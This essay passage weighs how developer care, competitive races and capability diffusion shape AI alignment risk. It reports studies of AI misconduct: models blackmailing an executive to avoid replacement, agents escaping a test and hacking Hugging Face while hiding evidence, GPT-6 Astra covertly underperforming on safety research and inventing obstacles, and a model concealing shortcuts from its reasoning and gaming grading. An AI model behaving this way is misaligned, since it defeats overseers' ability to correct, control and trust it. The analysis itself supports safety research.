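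The computing test may also miss capable models from large companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One model above that threshold is enough to bring a company under the California law. But if most of Anthropic's models are below it, a competitor might build comparable ones without exceeding it.

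SB 53 may not reach foreign companies either. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no published framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence, five months after the law took effect. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so low revenue can't explain why it had none. Its models may fall below the computing threshold, or California may have little power over a company that trains its models in China.

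Even a company that publishes a framework may not be doing much alignment work. xAI has one, but the panel gave the company a D for that domain because the framework doesn't tie its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it weaker than the company's main one and objects that it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. These laws make it easier to see what large developers do, but they don't set a minimum amount of alignment work, so the least careful developer could comply with all three while spending almost nothing on safety.

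### Whether careful developers have better-behaved models

The clearest comparison across many developers suggests that care isn't the main thing that determines alignment. If it were, Anthropic's models should behave best in tests and Mistral's or xAI's worst. In that comparison, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried blackmail.

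| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The two models with the highest rates came from companies in the index's top three, and the lowest rate in this group came from a company with an F. The researchers warned against reading much into the differences, because they developed the scenario mostly on Claude models, which may have raised Claude's rate. The scenario is also a single artificial situation, and these models are now well over a year old. But the result makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's greater care had given it a large advantage in alignment by mid-2025.

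Two other comparisons from that year covered only leading companies. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research built the tests and found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In the other comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested for scheming, made-up facts, and whether users could persuade a model to break its rules. Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 to be better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more likely than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI's models differed so much from each other that a single ranking of the two companies would not describe them well.

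Models from one company also differ in more recent tests. Kaplan's December figures include automated misalignment scores for four Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which complicates this trend because they may then behave differently.

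Careful developers might not get better results, even if their care is useful. One reason is that the alignment requirement may still be small for today's models, at least for ordinary use, and a modest budget is enough to meet a small requirement, as in the worked example. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

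Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also build the most capable models. A system that can work alone for a day has more opportunities than a chatbot that answers questions to do something its developers didn't intend, so these companies may need to do more than Mistral to align their models. Bensinger reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to hide the evidence. Similar incidents occurred at Anthropic. A weaker model might have stayed in its test environment only because it couldn't get out.

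Careful developers also look harder for problems and publish more of what they find. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs. A company that never runs such studies has no such findings to report, so counting reported failures would tend to make the most careful developers look worst. A fairer comparison would run the same audit on current models from all nine companies, with testers who don't work for any of them.

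### What the most careful developers have achieved

Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem is a good example of what a larger safety budget can pay for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Although Anthropic ranks first for care, nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat. This had worked well enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but it didn't prepare the model to act on its own with software tools.

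The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very like those in the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included good reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. A very different set of examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked about as well as the best of these with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on this set also did better in a broader audit.

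That audit matters because a company can stop a model from failing a test without removing the cause of the failure. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer that checked only the original test would have thought both models were fine.

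The successful training took little effort once the researchers knew what to do. Most of the effort went into finding the cause, comparing many sets of examples and checking whether the improvement carried over. Because Anthropic published the results, less careful developers can copy the method without repeating the research, so the work may have made alignment easier for everyone.

AI could soon make this kind of repair even easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems, worked on somewhat larger models, and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. If this holds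 up for frontier models, even a developer with two weeks for the work could fix many failures that have a good test, and care would matter most for failures that nobody can yet measure.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a new problem with the successor, which was doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone.

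OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on safety research when it kept abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. To check, they gave it pairs of technically identical coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no difference.

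The cause seems to be related to Astra's ethical doubts. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that excluding open refusals left a gap of 5 percentage points, but excluding every case where Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hold back safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. It couldn't rule out motives that don't appear in the written reasoning, and it hasn't found the exact cause.

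Secretly doing less safety research isn't power-seeking, so it doesn't make Astra misaligned in the sense of the difficulty premise. It is still bad for the most careful developers, who increasingly use AI for this research and would get less of it done than they think. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company found it because researchers complained that a project had been stuck for days. A developer with few safety researchers would have been less likely to notice.

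*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so its reasoning looked better but was less informative. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

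Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways developers check on it, but this may be getting less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice training that Kutasov and colleagues tested is an exception, but developers can't yet predict which other methods will generalize well.

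### A demanding benchmark or the best available

Even the most careful developers today fall well short of doing everything they could, so the failure of one wouldn't by itself show that alignment was too hard for anyone. The index's top score is a C+, and its reviewers named many precautions that the leading companies don't take, including independent audits and measurable danger thresholds. Anthropic didn't notice a large gap in its safety training until its models were already blackmailing people in tests.

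Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and that one company's example can put pressure on its competitors to follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the standard Anthropic is setting is still "woefully inadequate". The record so far can't settle their disagreement about how much work alignment will take, but it does show that careful developers can find and fix serious failures in today's models. However, they tend to discover these failures after training, sometimes by accident, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

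The most careful AI developer today could spend many times more on safety than Mistral and still spend far less than a company could with several years and no competitors. If Anthropic failed to align a much more capable system, a developer with that much time might still succeed. Anyone who judges the difficulty premise for the most careful developer should say whether they mean the most careful existing developer or the most careful possible one, because the premise could easily be true of the first but not the second.

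## Why the first developer to deploy may not be a careful one

Many forecasters judge alignment difficulty for whichever company deploys advanced AI first, rather than for a careful, typical or careless one. That company may be less careful than a typical one, because alignment work takes time and a company that does less of it can deploy sooner. In the earlier worked example, the most careful developer has a budget of 12 months for alignment work and the least careful has half a month. If both work at the same speed and use their full budgets, the careful one will deploy first only if it reaches the same capability more than 11 and a half months before the other.

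### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a random skill level between zero and some maximum, and a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so if that level is 0.4, the AI has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

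Suppose two teams have skills between 0 and 1, and their safety levels are fixed at 0.4 and 0.1. The careful team has a handicap of 0.3, so it wins only if its skill is more than 0.3 higher than its rival's. This happens with probability 0.7²/2, or about 25%, so the less careful team wins about 75% of the time. The risk of disaster is 0.6 if the careful team wins and 0.9 if its rival does. Choosing the winner by coin toss would give an average risk of 0.75, but the race gives 0.83 because the less careful team wins more often.

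If skills range from 0 to 4 instead, the teams are usually much more than 0.3 apart, and the handicap rarely changes the result. The less careful team then wins about 57% of the time, and the expected risk is 0.77. The chance that the careful team has more skill and still loses is about a quarter in the first race and 7% in the second. Being careful therefore loses a developer the lead mainly when its rivals are close in skill.

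These numbers also depend on how much being careful slows a team down. If precautions slow it down half as much, the handicap is 0.15, and the less careful team wins the first race 64% of the time instead of 75%. Reducing the alignment tax therefore also helps a careful developer stay ahead.

### When teams choose their own safety levels

The two-team case fixes the safety levels in advance, but Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose them. They assume that every team wants to avoid a disaster and that all teams are equally averse to losing. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the equilibria they find, the most skilled team always wins.

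For example, suppose each of two teams knows its own skill but not its rival's, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If skills range from 0 to 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its skill. A team with a skill of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with a skill of 0.2 chooses 0.1. These are the same safety levels as before, but now the more careful team wins, because its extra skill outweighs its extra precautions. Competition is still dangerous, since this winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, while a team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

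Whether the first developer to deploy will be a careful one depends on why companies differ in care. If careless companies are cutting corners to catch up, the leader is probably the most careful. But if they think the risk is small, they could be as skilled as anyone else, and one of them could deploy first. Lack of resources can't be the whole explanation, because the *AI Safety Index* gave Meta, one of the world's richest companies, an F for existential safety.

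Armstrong and colleagues also study how risk depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know about each other. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Range of skill | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
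|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because with many teams, at least one is likely to be good enough to win without cutting corners. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, because they mind less if a safe rival wins.

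The race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's skill, including its own, because no team then knows that it is behind and needs to take risks to catch up. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1, because it can slow down by that much without falling behind. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, however skilled it is.

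The highest score always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two countries. When each country knows only its own capabilities, the weaker one takes more risks, and luck means it can win. But luck also makes cutting corners less tempting, because a little extra speed no longer guarantees victory. Overall, the risk is usually lower when luck matters more. It is also lower when the countries know each other's capabilities, unless small leads decide the race.

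A country may also take risks because it misjudges its rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which led the United States into a risky effort to catch up. When the Americans learned in 1961 that they had been mistaken, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

A rival that is far behind may not be a danger. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a larger gap increases the risk in that model when the two sides are very hostile. The idea that distant rivals are less dangerous may therefore apply better to companies competing for customers than to countries that fear each other.

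### Whether one careful company can slow the others

A careful company would be less likely to fall behind if its rivals slowed down too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. But according to the same article, if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down as well.

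In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds that this response may be small. Gan models three laboratories that begin with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each spends half its compute on making AI more capable. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose these starting figures to illustrate the model, not as a forecast.

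If one laboratory cuts its share of compute for this research from 50% to 10%, the other two cut theirs only to 46%. By Gan's formulas, the careful laboratory would then finish in about 28 months and its rivals in 18 or 19, so the cut mainly makes it less likely to finish first. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%, compared with 52% if all three laboratories kept to 10%.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising safety controls and independent audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. Safety rules can even speed it up. In Gan's model, when every laboratory has to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of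 catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%.

Two other economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), are more hopeful that companies could restrain themselves. Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Disaster is possible whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. For risks in between, the companies could race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

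This restraint has limits. If safety research is already far behind, the leader may keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much. Restraint is also harder when companies can hide their most advanced systems, because one could build a large lead before a rival noticed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect fear of catastrophe to deter companies. It assumes that the winner takes everything, so a company that waits and comes second gets nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company that is behind still earns profits, so it has something to protect. How much the loser expects to keep may therefore matter as much as how dangerous the technology is.

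Companies may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause such delays, although it can also cause companies to deploy too early. If several companies are waiting for someone else to test the danger, the first to deploy may well be the one least worried about it.

### The developer that misjudges the danger

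The first developer to deploy a dangerous system may be no more reckless than its rivals. Suppose five equally careful developers each have a similar, dangerous system. Each wants to deploy only if its system is safe, but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one deploys a dangerous system. With ten developers, this rises to 65%.

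When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides what happens, however sensible the group is on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one to start a plague of rabbits.

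The 41% figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they use similar tests and read the same research. If a flaw in a shared test always fooled either all five developers or none, the chance that anyone would deploy would stay at 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and 41%. Commercial pressure could increase each company's own chance of error, though, since a company eager to release a system may be too easily convinced that it is safe.

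Developers can correct for the curse if they know about it. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to an auction, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. An AI developer could similarly ask what it should believe if every other company had decided that a system like its own was too dangerous. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that whether the curse applies to an agent depends on how it reasons. But a company in a race may treat its rivals' restraint as a chance to get ahead when it should treat it as a warning.

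Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge a historical objection to discouraging people from acting alone, which is that a lot of progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of what they did. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential to authority. The objection is also weaker for advanced AI, because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again if a misaligned system took over.

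### Whether care and capability go together

Careful developers could still be the most likely to deploy first if they were also better at building AI. Carlsmith says that social responsibility is correlated with talent and access to resources. But he also suggests that companies investing less in alignment may improve their systems faster, which would leave the most powerful AI with the least cautious developers. In the first two-team race, the careful team would need an average skill advantage of 0.3 to win half the time, and 0.6 to win three-quarters of the time.

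The evidence from late 2026 supports Carlsmith's correlation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in the *AI Safety Index* and also build the most capable models. The first developer of much more advanced AI is therefore likely to be more careful than a company picked at random from the nine in the index.

The link between care and capability may not last, because its cause is unclear. A reputation for safety may attract talented staff and customers, which would help a careful company stay ahead. Or successful companies may have more money for safety teams and for the published policies that the index rewards. If that is the main reason, a company that started to fall behind might cut its safety work to catch up.

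The correlation across nine companies also doesn't predict which of the top three will deploy first. They are close competitors, so a few months of extra care could change the order. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model could have this effect if OpenAI and Google carry on as before.

Carlsmith also points out that safety hasn't collapsed in many industries that reward companies for being first. His example is the pharmaceutical industry, where he thinks regulation, legal liability and market forces may have kept standards high. A drug company gains little by skipping trials if a regulator will then refuse to approve the drug. AI companies in the United States don't face an equivalent barrier, since the state laws described earlier don't require a minimum amount of alignment work. The example therefore gives little reason to expect today's AI companies to behave like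 drug companies.

In the earlier worked example, the three developers failed to align their systems 32%, 68% and 95% of the time. If each is equally likely to deploy first, the first developer fails 65% of the time. This rises to 74% if the least careful developer is first half the time, the typical one 30% of the time and the most careful 20%. It falls to 55% if the most and least careful developers' chances of being first are swapped. A forecaster who is judging alignment difficulty for the first developer should therefore say how likely they think each kind of developer is to deploy first.

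## How quickly other developers catch up

The first developer to build advanced AI probably won't be the only one for long. Until others catch up, the risk depends on how careful that developer is. As others reach the same capability, any of them could deploy a misaligned system, and some may be much less careful than the first.

Suppose that in the earlier worked example, the most careful developer reaches the capability first, the typical one follows three months later, and the least careful one three months after that. If alignment takes the same amount of work for everyone, they all succeed only when the smallest safety budget covers that work. The chance that at least one developer with this capability will fail is therefore 32% at first, 68% after three months and 95% after six.

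The careful developer is in the lead but would deploy last, because it needs 12 months to finish its alignment work. The typical developer would deploy in month six, and the least careful developer two weeks later. To deploy before both, the careful developer would have to end its alignment work within six months, which would raise its chance of failure from 32% to 50%.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developer to others, is less dangerous if alignment methods spread too. If copying the leader's methods cut the median requirement from six months to half a month, the least careful developer would fail 50% of the time instead of 95%. But developers can copy a capability without the safety work, and usually have a stronger commercial reason to copy the capability.

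### Why more developers could mean more risk

Carlsmith argues that once some developers can build APS systems, more and more others around the world will probably become able to, unless someone actively tries to prevent it. He expects these developers to differ substantially in their beliefs, values and incentives if they don't coordinate closely.

Carlsmith's argument applies only if alignment takes a substantial amount of caution and social responsibility. Each additional developer then makes it more likely that at least one won't be careful enough. If alignment were so easy that every developer achieved it by default, the number of developers wouldn't matter. In a footnote, he suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, the auction problem that Bostrom and colleagues also use.

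More competitors could also make careful developers less careful. Carlsmith suggests they might deploy a system that falls short of their own standards because they expect a competitor to deploy something worse. A forecast for the most careful developer therefore also has to account for diffusion.

Carlsmith expects the number of developers to grow "over time", but he doesn't say how quickly. With a ten-year lead, the leading developer can finish its alignment work and publish its methods before anyone else can build a comparable system, but with a three-month lead it can do very little of this.

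### How capabilities spread

A developer can learn a lot from seeing what works for its rivals. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a research advance, then other companies work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI started one of these cycles in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Every major laboratory was already publishing research on this approach, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview.

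Better algorithms reduce the compute that a follower needs. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) scores higher than the original GPT-4 (March 2023), with about a sixth of the estimated training compute. A company may not even have to train a new model from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that every improvement in its GLM-5.3 model came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of data. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model, only two months earlier.

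Better algorithms and cheaper chips eventually make a capability available to individuals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance from a year or less before. But a home computer can't run thousands of copies of a model, and the largest open models are far too big to run on a home computer at all. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

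Theft could eliminate the lag. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole system, possibly before its developer has released it, but not the staff who monitor it.

A company can also publish its model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware then gets the capability that day and can remove the model's safeguards. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks are open in some form. But companies are waiting longer to publish weights after they announce a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, and Meta has moved from open models to a closed one.

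### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, shows that the practice has spread from universities to industry. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

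Distillation is cheap because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly. But according to NDTV, it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips.

In September 2026, American authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. At meetings in July, US officials had warned that some of this could amount to theft of intellectual property, while Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a widespread belief that distillation explains Chinese laboratories' rapid progress in recent years, though several of the leading laboratories deny this.

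The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked for signs of distillation in how quickly models improved. On one index, Chinese models began improving faster than American ones between August and October 2025, even though American companies had more compute and better models to help with their research. Distillation could explain this, but catching up is also easier when someone else has shown what is possible, and Chinese companies may have trained heavily on the skills that the index tests. scaling01 concludes only that distillation accounts for some of the progress. Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the matter, since post-training is a natural stage for using another model's answers.

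Tom's Hardware also reports that American companies are making distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. It estimates that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind. If they do, it would be hard to tell how important distillation had been, because the United States is also restricting China's access to chips.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models, which are mainly Chinese, with the best closed models, which users can reach only through services the developer controls. The gap between the leading closed developers is smaller, and scaling01 finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed basically the same path.

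Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general capability. In October 2025, it found that open models had been an average of three months behind closed ones since January 2023. The average for the first five months of 2026 was four months. To get the 2026 figure, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

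*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Several other measurements cover hacking, one of the skills that count towards making a system advanced in Carlsmith's sense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. According to its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI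 had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's general capability near that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Two other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, which Lyptus Research measured by how long the tasks would take a human. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag of GLM-5.3 with an Epoch AI index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits (programs that take advantage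 of software flaws).

| Measured by | Date | Capability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

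GLM-5.3 shows how a capability can reach a less careful developer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Roughly the same ability had spread in just over four months from a company graded C+ in the *AI Safety Index* to one graded D-.

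Safety work did not spread as quickly as capability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. These safeguards are meant to stop misuse, so the result is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 is aligned. But it does show that a follower can match a leader's capability without matching its precautions.

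### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, which makes their models look better than they are at unfamiliar work. The private figure may be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where technical faults can lower the scores.

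CAISI found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a public test of graduate-level science. On an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The two tests measure different skills, so training for the public one may not fully explain the difference.

Some indexes also give more weight to the skills that open models are best at. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that mostly measures short coding problems and agentic tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

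Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from resampled results and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gave a lag of four months, which would have been six if the open model's main score had to be strictly higher. Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, counting from the release of o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, find that DeepSeek needed eight and a half months and an updated version of R1 to catch up with o1-preview.

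The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model appeared.

All of these backward-looking measurements show how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are today. But a leader deciding how much time it has for alignment needs to know when others will match its current system. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would take almost nine months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match its general capability, much longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test in less than half that projected time, but the test covers only one skill.

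### Models that companies haven't released

Estimates usually measure the lag from the date a company releases or announces a model, but its staff may have been using the model for months by then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If the count starts on that date, Z.ai took about five and a half months to come close to Mythos Preview on the Chrome test, rather than just over four.

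Followers also test their models before release, which offsets part of this difference. But Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the measured one, and a leader may have more time for alignment than the table shows. Keeping a model private can extend that time, because competitors can't distil a model they can't access.

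### Whether the lag will stay at a few months

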